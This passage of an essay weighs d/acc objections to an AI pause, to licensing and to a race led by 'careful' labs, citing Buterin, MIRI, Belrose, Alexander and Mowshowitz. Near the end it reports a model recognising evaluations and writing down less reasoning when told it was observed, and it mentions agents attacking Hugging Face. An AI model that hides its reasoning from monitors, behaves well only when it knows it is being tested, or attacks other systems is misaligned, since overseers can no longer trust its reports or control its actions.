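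Controls on factories do much less about chips that people already own. States could use sales records to trace most of the large clusters, but the draft doesn't require owners to register every loose chip. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, though people would presumably keep them longer if they couldn't buy new ones. Later chips could also be designed to require permission to run, which would extend control beyond the factory. These measures all assume that dangerous work needs specialized chips, and controlling the supply chain will no longer be useful once gaming cards are good enough for that work.

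The table above assumes that efficiency keeps improving at its usual rate, but a halt that restricted research would slow the people who improve it, because they would lose their large experiments, their investors and most of their chances to publish. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 3. A result that takes 10^26 FLOP would then need about 17.6 years to come under the limit of 10^24, and about 44 years to reach the laptop. Even a leaky ban on research could therefore delay both by many years.

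Nobody has measured how far a ban would reduce the rate, and 1.3 may be optimistic. There is some reason to hope for a large reduction. Scher and colleagues think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, and most researchers would rather have a legal job. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the efficiency gains it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older design to the transformer. If progress depends on a few big discoveries that help mainly in large training runs, a ban on such runs should make those discoveries harder to find and to recognize. But a secret laboratory that did find one would gain a great deal.

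AI itself might do the forbidden research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI may automate algorithmic work early. MIRI's draft would let existing models keep running. In August 2025, it wasn't obvious to Scher and colleagues that those models could substantially advance superintelligence. If a pause starts after models can do that, inspectors will have to check what people use them for, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues say this might become impossible, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop soon.

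The last answer is that a pause can end. Safety researchers might solve alignment before the limits stop working, and then it wouldn't matter that someone with a laptop could have broken the ban later. This answers the laptop argument against a pause of a few years, but it is a less convincing defense of MIRI's plan, which has no end date. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Before lifting restrictions, they would want, among other things, a years-long record of solving alignment problems, wide agreement that the methods work, and possibly a globally monitored project to develop AI. Such a project could recreate the monopoly that the pause had avoided, along with its risk of lock-in.

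### Displacement and overhang

Some critics think a pause would backfire long before anyone built a superintelligence on a laptop. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) predicted that illegal laboratories would operate inside the countries that paused, remotely controlling hardware in countries that hadn't. She expected them to care less about safety than the legal laboratories they replaced. Belrose isn't a d/acc author. Later that year, she and Quintin Pope, who isn't one either, argued that AI is easy to control. If they are right, a pause would avert less danger, which weakens the case for one.

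Her prediction is plausible for a pause in one country or a few. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need only a couple of years. Their draft agreement is meant to prevent this. Members would refuse by default to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They would also be responsible for each part of a banned project on their own territory. This would cover a case almost exactly like Belrose's scenario, in which a company in one country employs somebody in a second to run chips in a third.

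It is still unclear whether governments would ever sign an agreement to pause. When a commenter defended a pause as a stop-gap on the way to international rules, Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap doesn't mean a global pause will follow. She thinks a global pause is highly unlikely and asks whether a partial one that never spreads would be worse than none. Pause advocates need to answer that question, and the MIRI draft doesn't. Scher and colleagues concede in the draft that the political will doesn't yet exist, and propose to build toward it in stages.

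Belrose also fears that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. While companies can't train larger models, chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving. This builds up unused potential, known as "overhang", so the first models after the pause could be far more capable than the last ones before it, and nobody would have had the chance to study the steps in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 5 times a year. If companies kept building data centers at that pace through a two-year pause, and efficiency kept tripling each year, the first run afterwards would have 25 times the compute and get 9 times as much out of each unit. Together, that is a 225-fold increase in one step, instead of two yearly steps of 15-fold each.

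That is close to a worst case. Companies would have less reason to build data centers they couldn't use for training, although running existing models would still take a lot of chips. AI Impacts, a research group, concluded that there are no examples of such an overhang in other technologies. A reader objected that progress in other technologies is usually limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, so the lack of past examples is only weak reassurance.

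The kind of pause matters more. A pause that stops only the largest training runs, and leaves research and chipmaking alone, would let almost everything Belrose fears accumulate. MIRI's draft would also restrict improvements to algorithms and chips, so much less could build up.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that there is little or no overhang at present, because developers discover each new technique about as soon as the hardware can support it. He considers this fortunate and a reason to be wary of dramatic intervention, since hardware shortages already keep progress at a manageable speed. A pause advocate can instead conclude that a halt is safer to begin before an overhang builds up. Both readings imply that whoever stops training should also stop hardware from accumulating.

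Belrose's remaining objection is that a pause would stall the alignment research it is supposed to make time for. She expects that researchers who can't test their ideas on new models would come to accept plausible but false theories as orthodoxy. Under MIRI's draft, they could still experiment on existing models, including dozens trained with more compute than the ban allows, and the coalition could approve larger runs for safety evaluations. That should give the field new evidence for some years, but researchers would have to use evidence about today's systems to judge whether a much more capable one was safe to build.

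## Why does d/acc object to licensing?

Under licensing, only developers with official permission could work on advanced AI. In his 2023 essay, Buterin is more sympathetic to a ban than to licensing. A license lets its holder build a powerful technology that others may not, whereas a pause holds every developer back. Licensing can look like a moderate alternative to a pause because a regulator could reject one dangerous project without stopping the others.

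### How licensing was meant to work

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Developers would have to test, for example, whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and independent auditors would check that they complied. Later that month, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two colleagues added that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits.

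Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues described such a system in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). It would cover "frontier" models, meaning highly capable ones that might threaten public safety, and they suggested 10^26 FLOP of training as a possible threshold. Experts and officials would agree on standards, and developers would register with a regulator and tell it what they were building. Before deploying a model, a developer would assess its dangers, let outsiders examine it, and use the results to decide how widely to offer it. The developer would keep watching for new dangers after deployment.

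The regulator could punish violations after the fact, or it could require a license. A license to deploy resembles the approval a drug company needs before it sells a medicine. A license to develop would be required before training and would also cover models meant only for internal use. Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as one option among several. They thought that only the most dangerous AI would justify it, and that it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

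### How permission could become power

In 2023 Buterin described licensing as an attempt to restrict AI development to fewer people, and he thought the public was pushing back for that reason. He has never set out a full case against licensing. The arguments about cost and political influence come mostly from other critics, some of whom have money at stake.

One objection is that licensing costs burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year, whatever the company's size. A startup with revenue of $10 million would spend half of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent. Delay also hurts the startup more, because it may run out of money while waiting for a license.

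Large companies may also get to shape the rules. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, can happen without bribery. An agency that licenses frontier AI needs people who understand it, and many of them work for the companies that would apply for licenses. At the Senate hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman replied that he loved his current job, but offered to recommend other people. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Experts from large companies may sincerely regard their employers' habits as good practice and write them into the standards. For instance, a rule that developers must keep their weights secret would change little for OpenAI but would end open-weight development.

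Almost any rule can also be accused of regulatory capture. In a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, an investor at the venture capital firm, which invests in AI startups, called a 2024 California bill "blatant regulatory capture". The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety measures, but not to get a license. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which would be odd if they expected to benefit from it. TIME had reported in June 2023 that OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its planned AI law, weeks after Altman's testimony. A company can favor licensing in general and still resist each particular rule that would constrain it. A captured agency might therefore be too lenient toward the largest developers, and pause advocates have as much reason to fear that as d/acc does.

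Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies. He says nobody can guarantee that people will use a general-purpose model only for good, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insisted on a guarantee would have to keep the model itself from the public and let people use it only through a controlled service such as ChatGPT. Employees of the licensed company would still have the whole model. If AI became very powerful, so would they, along with anyone ruthless enough to steal a copy. Howard fears that this would undo the Enlightenment's spreading of knowledge and power, and he wants governments to regulate what people do with AI instead of its development.

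Howard's argument is persuasive when the main danger is a small group dominating everyone else, but much less so when any one of millions of users could start a pandemic, because equal access gives all of them the means to do it. d/acc's answer is to build defenses against pandemics, but that takes time, and licensing could provide some of that time.

The wording of a rule can also favor large companies by accident. In a later essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard distinguishes releasing a model's weights from deploying the model in a product or service. By 2024 OpenAI had gone years releasing few if any significant language models, and Google and Anthropic mostly withheld their best ones too. A law that restricted only releases would therefore burden people who gave models away but not the biggest companies. Legislators can fix this by covering deployment, as *Frontier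 AI Regulation* proposed. It is harder to cover a company's internal use of its models, which Howard expects to bring the greatest advantage.

Buterin's own main worry in 2025 was that governments would exempt their militaries. He thinks that if a superintelligence causes a catastrophe, the people responsible will most likely be in a military, because militaries are willing to do frightening things and make mistakes. Governments by default exempt their armed forces, and the contractors that work closely with them, from safety rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A licensing system with such an exemption would restrict university laboratories but not weapons programs.

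This objection is stronger against a national license than against an international pause. A government that licenses companies has little reason to license itself, whereas a treaty is meant to bind governments. Governments that agree to a pause might still cheat at military sites, which are the hardest places to inspect. Buterin also thinks it is easier to add exemptions to a legal restriction than to a technical one that affects all hardware at once.

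Buterin adds that the authority may itself be the source of the danger, citing Covid. Research funded by several major governments may have caused the pandemic, though this is unproven, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. If a single licensing agency misjudged which AI was dangerous, every developer would have to follow its mistake. Under a pause, officials can also misjudge what to prohibit, but they don't have to evaluate each applicant's methods.

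People shut out by the licensed companies may try to evade licensing. In *Import AI 351*, Jack Clark (2023) predicted that if governments required a license to develop something, people would find ways to develop it untraceably. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which might benefit from licensing. His example was Shoggoth Systems, an anonymous network for distributing code and AI models without a central host. Such a network could spread already trained weights, but it wouldn't supply the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. Evasion is therefore a bigger problem for licensing the use of models than for licensing the largest training runs.

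### A delay in preference to a monopoly

Buterin's main evidence about public opinion is a set of nine polls he ran in November 2023. He asked people to suppose that a technology was too dangerous for everyone to have, and to choose between a ten-year delay and a monopoly. He ran the polls on three social media platforms, varying whether the monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body.

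Delay won all nine polls, usually by at least two to one, which surprised Buterin. The polls weren't independent, because they all reached Buterin's followers. Each also had few respondents, who chose for themselves whether to vote. The consistent results show that this audience dislikes monopolies whoever the monopolist is, but, as Nielsen's objection about Buterin's followers implies, they can't show how the public would vote. Clark called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". They were unscientific, but "probably high-signal" is too favorable.

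Better surveys support only part of the result. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation. Seventy-two percent wanted to slow down AI development, and 56 percent supported a federal agency to regulate it. Most respondents apparently did not see a regulator as a step toward monopoly.

The polls also didn't ask about licensing. Buterin applies them to licensing by assuming that only a few developers would get licenses. If he is right, the results are evidence against licensing and for a pause, since his respondents chose to wait ten years for a technology rather than let one party have it first. But a system that licensed every developer who met its standards might have ten or fifty license holders, and someone who hates the idea of one government controlling AI might accept that. In that case, the results would still favor a pause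 over a monopoly but would be weak evidence about licensing.

Buterin drew two lessons from the result. Near the beginning of the essay, he worries that people have become too ready to give up the benefits of technology, because a ten-year delay would mean losing so much. Near the end, he treats the result as something that anyone who wants to regulate AI should understand. The two lessons are compatible, since a delay can do great harm and still be better than a monopoly, but a pause advocate who cites his polls should know that he then considered a ten-year delay a serious loss.

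The second lesson led Buterin to ask about banning the most advanced research, perhaps with an exception for biomedical AI, and requiring open source for everything else. He thought this might be more popular than licensing, but he did not poll it. Compulsory open source would give everyone more equal access and make AI less profitable, so companies would have less reason to race toward the limit.

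Such a ban would leave officials with less discretion than licensing does. They would have to decide whether a project was above the line, but not whether its developer deserved trust. The biomedical exception would bring some of that discretion back, because someone would have to judge which projects qualified. A system that designs proteins could help make a vaccine or a weapon, and a company could describe a general-purpose model as a medical one.

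Compulsory open source has its own problems. Nobody can take back a published model, so an agency that set the legal limit too high could not correct its mistake by lowering it later. Users could also improve a legal model until it did things the ban was meant to prevent. And somebody would have to pay for the work. Buterin concedes that avoiding central points of control conflicts with many ordinary business models, so he wants new ways to fund projects that benefit everyone. No such funding exists on the scale needed for AI models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Progress might slow as a result, which pause advocates would welcome but companies would see as a burden.

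Buterin has since promoted a milder, voluntary version of the same idea for software. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies*, he now wants more programmers to use copyleft, a type of copyright license that lets people build on published code only if they share the source code of what they build. Copyleft requires no state permit. It also doesn't bind a company that writes all its own code, which the largest AI developers could afford to do.

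### What earlier rules did to competition

The best-known evidence that regulation strengthens large companies comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the law took effect. A week after it did, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained market share.

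Economists usually measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. Four equal companies give 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one closes and the others divide its customers equally, the total rises 33 percent, to about 3,333. The GDPR raised concentration by about half that percentage.

By the end of 2018, the overall changes in the number of vendors and in concentration had disappeared, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. These results support the claim that strict rules can favor the largest companies, and they suggest that the effect is strongest where enforcement is most likely. They are weak evidence that such rules create a lasting monopoly. The GDPR also isn't a licensing system. It applies to small companies as well as large ones, and websites could drop a vendor within days, whereas AI companies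 spend years building their position.

American aviation is a closer parallel, because airlines needed permission to enter the market. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly scheduled routes between states. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic service, and it approved none. But the Board judged whether the country needed another airline, and limiting competition was part of its job. A different agency certified that airlines were safe. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, new airlines entered and the safety rules remained. An AI agency that judges only whether a model is safe should harm competition less than one that can judge whether another developer is needed.

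China already requires something much like a license for some AI services. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public AI services able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so official approval hasn't produced anything close to a monopoly there. But it has given the state a say over content, because the rules require the services to uphold "core socialist values". That is some evidence for d/acc's fear of a chokepoint, a single point of control whose holder decides who may use a technology, even where many companies compete.

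### Rules for the largest developers only

Rules can spare small developers, as recent laws do, so supporters of regulation have a good reply to the argument about cost. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, while developers of smaller models have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above 10^26 FLOP. Illinois also uses a size threshold to spare small developers. Neither the EU nor the New York law requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

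A licensing threshold can exempt small companies from the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a $10 million startup, but less than 1 percent of the revenue of any company above a $500 million threshold. A compute threshold has a similar effect. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million if an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, and a company that can pay for that can probably afford another $5 million. Such rules restrain the most powerful developers first, which d/acc supporters should like.

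Buterin largely accepts the reply. Many critics called SB 1047 a threat to open source, but he disagreed because of the bill's thresholds. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in his *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill affected only developers that spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, spent $10 million on adapting such a model, or rented out a very large computer cluster.

Buterin objected that the bill, like most regulation, was too closely tailored to the present. DeepSeek v3, one of the best models when he wrote, had cost only $6 million to train. That figure excludes the research before the final training run, but the run would need to cost more than sixteen times as much to reach the bill's threshold. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 do more of their computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill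 in September 2024, he similarly argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

A threshold that spares small developers will therefore cover less and less of what the law was meant to control. If efficiency triples each year, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP a hundredfold in a little over four years to keep covering the same capabilities. At today's chip prices, a training run at the new threshold would cost about $1.4 million, and compliance at $5 million a year would cost several times that. Most of the small companies that the original threshold protected would then face the full burden, and the argument about cost would apply again.

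Regulators can avoid this by keeping the threshold high and covering only the newest capabilities, but they would have to accept that older ones spread to everyone within a few years. That is tolerable if the world uses those years to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws that a new model can find. This approach fits d/acc well, but it doesn't help when no defense exists against a capability. Buterin's preferred alternative, legal liability for harm, has a similar weakness when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

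Thresholds also leave the argument about power mostly intact. Under a licensing system, a small developer would be exempt only while it stayed small. To challenge the leading companies, it would have to cross the threshold and apply to an agency those companies had advised. By then it might easily afford the application, but a refusal would keep it from challenging them.

### Exclusive access without a license

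In 2026 OpenAI created a privileged group of users although no law required it. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, though OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak program.

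The restriction is understandable because a tool that finds security holes helps attackers as well as defenders. But OpenAI chose the members of the group, and people it leaves out have no right of appeal. A small software project outside the group may have to defend itself against attackers who have obtained similar tools elsewhere. In June, before Astra appeared, the software developer Armin Ronacher complained about AI companies that train their models on public works and then stop open-source developers from using those models to train their own. He accepts that some restrictions may be defensible, but objects to letting companies persuade people that being shut out is in their own interest.

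The Astra case weakens the claim that licensing creates chokepoints, because a chokepoint formed there without licensing. A public agency could even improve matters, for example by publishing the criteria for access and making the company admit hospitals and volunteer programmers who qualify. But OpenAI cannot stop a competitor from offering the same capabilities to the people it has refused. A licensing agency could, and if it agreed with OpenAI about whom to trust, those people would be unable to get the capabilities from any other company.

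## Why does d/acc reject a lead for the trustworthy?

OpenAI's limits on Astra require outsiders to trust the company's judgment about who should have one dangerous capability. Some people who fear superintelligence would trust a careful country or company with much more. They want it to build superintelligence first and then use its advantage to restrain everyone else. Buterin finds this harder to accept than a pause because it speeds up the dangerous work and leaves one group in control of the result.

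### An American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company fired him in 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies and do a decade of research in a year or less. He thought the first country to reach superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and that China might get there by stealing American models, which the laboratories were guarding badly. He wanted much tighter security and expected the US government to bring the leading AI work into a national project by 2027 or 2028.

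Aschenbrenner's plan for safety depends on the size of the lead. A country that is two months ahead can't stop to fix an alignment problem without risking its lead, but one that is two years ahead can spend six months on the problem and still finish first. The United States and its allies would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted limits on dangerous AI. His model is Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons.

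Buterin objected in January 2025 that such a plan may combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization. The leader has to rush to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align one, and its rivals have to rush too, because the loser must accept the winner's terms. The winner then has a superintelligence and forbids other countries to build their own, the same monopoly that would make MAGIC so hard to remove. MAGIC's members would at least have chosen to join, whereas China would be negotiating with a country that could already defeat it.

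Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that China will race whatever the United States does, and that an American victory is better than a Chinese one. This is a serious argument against the United States halting alone, but it is much weaker against an agreement that binds both countries, unless such an agreement is impossible.

### Scott Alexander's fallback

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports an international pause, or Plan A. In the blog's "AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State", he defends the chip inspections a pause would need, comparing them to the American rules for medicines such as Xanax. He thinks Plan A is possible but will probably fail, and in "Against SURA", published on 31 October 2026, he argues that people should protect the fallback, which he calls Plan C.

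Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead as possible of those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies (perhaps only one by then) pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before a careless competitor catches up.

SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", would hinder a lead for the trustworthy. By Alexander's definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in his reply, its supporters say a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. They say its employees should quit even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than its competitors. They also say a country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to continue.

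Alexander had been impatient with people who confused this with an ordinary pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing a mutually enforceable agreement with China, while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause that the supporter doesn't want. By autumn 2026 some people did want a unilateral pause, and a few had acted on that view. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, and that his post went viral.

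Alexander worries that many such resignations would weaken Plan C if no treaty follows. Plan C needs careful people inside the leading companies to insist on using the lead for safety work, even when the company could make money by not doing so. If those people leave, less worried people will take their jobs, or their company will fall behind one that never had such employees. Alexander also thinks most futures in which humanity survives may be ones where Plan A failed and Plan C worked, so he doesn't want to weaken Plan C to slightly improve the odds of Plan A.

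The effect of a wave of resignations on humanity's odds of survival depends heavily on how likely Plan C is. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Plan A has a 20 percent chance of happening and that humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving if it does. The resignations raise the chance of Plan A to 25 percent but lower the chance of survival under Plan C by 5 percentage points.

| Odds of survival under Plan C before the resignations | Overall odds without them | Overall odds with them |
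|---|---|---|
| 75% | 79% | 76.3% |
| 50% | 59% | 57.5% |
| 20% | 35% | 35% |
| 10% | 27% | 27.5% |

With these numbers, people should resign only if they give Plan C less than a 20 percent chance. Alexander gives it a much higher chance. He puts the overall risk of doom at 25 percent, and he told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 percent of the time. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. He also thinks a country should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory working toward superintelligence.

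### Critics who want a pause

Mowshowitz replied on 2 November. He agrees that people have to plan for the failure of Plan A, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that resignations cause the loss shown in the third column. Losing every careful employee would hurt Plan C, but one more resignation might help it, and he expects that reasonable versions of SURA would on balance be good for both plans. In the example, removing the 5-point loss makes the resignations worthwhile in every row.

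Coxon's case gives him some support. In the days after the resignation, public attention to AI risk rose sharply and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also become public that summer, and in *The Curve Bends You* Mowshowitz himself credits a combination of events. Nobody can say how much of the change came from one resignation, and a hundredth resignation would probably get less attention than the first.

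Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds. He thinks it is wrong to work on something that might kill everyone, even if somebody else would otherwise do it. He accepts that the benefits could at some point outweigh the wrong, but he wants people who choose to do the work to admit what they are doing.

After "Against SURA", Alexander looked for a way for employees to stay and still pressure their companies. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that a dozen top researchers who threaten to walk out have great bargaining power because they are so hard to replace. If OpenAI's managers ordered a switch to a design that was harder to monitor, saying that Anthropic would otherwise build it first, the researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse too. Under competition law, such deals are less risky for employees than for their companies.

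This is a good answer to the claim that conscientious people must quit, since somebody who has already left can't go on strike. But it is in tension with Alexander's other argument, that one reason to stay is that somebody else would do the work. If the researchers are so hard to replace, a company that loses them will slow down. Alexander can reply that only the careful company would slow down, but that depends on which companies people leave.

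Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, criticized Alexander on 3 November. He favors a conditional unilateral pause, in which a developer stops under certain conditions without waiting for a treaty. Supporters of SURA, as Alexander defines it, want the developer to stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

Suppose a company with a nine-month lead stopped training and announced that it would resume if a rival came within three months of it. It would risk six months of its lead and keep the other three. Rivals that were also worried would have a reason to slow down, because they would know that the leader wasn't using the time to get further ahead. A rival that wanted to win would simply catch up, and the race would start again with a smaller gap. (These terms are only an illustration.)

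Plan C also ends with the leader pausing, so the disagreement is partly about timing. An early pause may persuade others to stop while negotiations are still possible, and it involves less dangerous models. The argument for waiting is that safety research may be more useful when researchers can study something close to the final system. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds that researchers could spend decades studying what nobody understands about today's models. There do seem to be enough problems to study, but that doesn't show that solutions found in today's models would work in a superintelligence.

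### Buterin's test for Plan C

Buterin published *Contra Scott on SURA* on 28 November 2026 and said he had "medium confidence in all of this". He bases much of his case on Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, from which he learned to treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

One of those essays, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", distinguishes symmetric weapons from asymmetric ones. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people. Logical debate is asymmetric because, at least under ideal conditions, it favors whoever has the truth on their side. People who rely on symmetric weapons win only if they happen to be stronger.

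A technological lead is a symmetric weapon because it can help a careful company make AI safe or help a tyrant make his rule permanent. Any group can also tell itself that powerful AI is dangerous and that its own members are the good guys, and conclude that it should build such AI first, which is the reasoning behind Plan C. Buterin compares Alexander's plan with an openly domineering post by an American tech entrepreneur. He finds Alexander far wiser and better intentioned, but thinks the two plans are basically the same.

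He also doubts that most conflicts have a good side and a bad side. He quotes a Chinese podcast that, in discussing a dispute over Bitcoin's design, describes tragedy as a collision between two ideals that are both right. If most conflicts are like this, a group that does whatever it takes to win will often destroy something as valuable as what it is protecting, and to outsiders it will look much like a selfish one.

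The comparison with the entrepreneur is a little unfair to Alexander, who would prefer a treaty (Plan A) and wants a lead (Plan C) only if there isn't one. But the careful companies have to build their lead now, while governments might still be negotiating, and foreign governments that see this have a reason to doubt that Americans want a treaty. Pursuing Plan C may therefore cause Plan A to fail. Alexander makes the same kind of complaint about SURA, that pursuing one plan damages the other.

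Buterin attributes both versions of the plan to a shift in the San Francisco Bay Area's intellectual culture around AI, from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. A large coalition needs terms that people with different interests can accept, even if they don't trust one another. In a small coalition, people who already agree look for a way to win with the members they have. Plan A is a large-coalition project because both the United States and China must accept it. Plan C requires the consent of only a few companies, although its results affect everyone else.

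Buterin has made a similar complaint about campaigns for AI safety. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute a large amount of a joke cryptocurrency, which it sold for around $500 million, far more than he had expected. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he now fears that the institute's political work could lead governments to ban open-source systems or put one "approved" company in charge of AI. "They make the rest of the world your enemy", he said of such approaches.

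A small coalition does have the advantage of speed. Three companies can agree in a week, whereas a treaty may take years. If superintelligence is less than three years away, as many people in the companies believe, a plan that needs everybody's consent may come too late. Buterin's moral test can't resolve this timing problem, so he also has to challenge the claim that Plan C would work.

### Could a short lead be enough?

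Buterin thinks Plan C relies on doubtful premises about alignment, control of AI and keeping a lead. The available evidence mostly supports him.

The lead is probably short. MIRI's researchers put the American lead over China at around six months, and Habryka and Alexander were discussing 6 to 12 months. The careful companies would have only that long for work they couldn't do earlier, and less if a rival stole the model or learned from its answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't think enough of the earlier work has been done. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

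Supporters of Plan C expect AI to do much of the research, so six months might achieve what used to take decades. Mowshowitz agrees that, if the plan succeeded, companies would keep their models roughly aligned with temporary fixes until the models could take over the alignment research. In *The Curve Bends You*, he calls this close to the worst possible plan, because alignment is one of the hardest things for an AI to get right even if its goals are good, and each generation of models would pass on and amplify the mistakes of the last. Fast research also doesn't help if humans can't tell whether the results are correct.

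The company would also have to recognize the critical point when it came. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that researchers were testing it. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the researchers told it that somebody was reading. The testers said they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company in this position might pause too late. It might also finish its safety work, see good results and release a system that behaved well only because it had recognized the test.

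Even if Plan C succeeds, it ends by releasing an aligned superintelligence into a world that had no say in its design. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #197* that nobody has a good plan for what to do with a superintelligence, even an aligned one, and that there would be strong pressure to hand the future over to it. If the company kept control instead, Buterin's concern about lock-in would apply to the company, so he would have a reason to reject Plan C even if he shared Alexander's confidence about alignment. Habryka's objection to a short lead would be much weaker if that confidence were justified.

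### Open weights and the transparent sandbox

Buterin, Mowshowitz and Irving all reject the idea that careful people should race to build AI. Buterin and Mowshowitz disagree about developers releasing models that anyone can run. Buterin sees such models as protection against a small coalition, while Mowshowitz sees them as a danger that nobody can withdraw after release.

Buterin has sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. American companies accuse some of them of "distillation attacks", meaning training their own models on a stronger model's answers without permission. Buterin finds it hard to take the insult seriously. At the start of his essay, he says it is natural for people who expect AI to be a revolution on the scale of industrialization to want everyone to share it, and to object when a few people in one country can decide who will be a second-class citizen.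 He points out that much of the world learned in the 19th century what it means to face industrialized opponents without having industry of its own.

Mowshowitz says in a section heading of *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. In a separate discussion of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, he argues that a law can't prevent catastrophes if it lets anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides about it. This is hard to dispute for a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself. For weaker models, the argument depends on whether defenders can fix vulnerabilities before attackers use them, and d/acc supporters are more hopeful about that.

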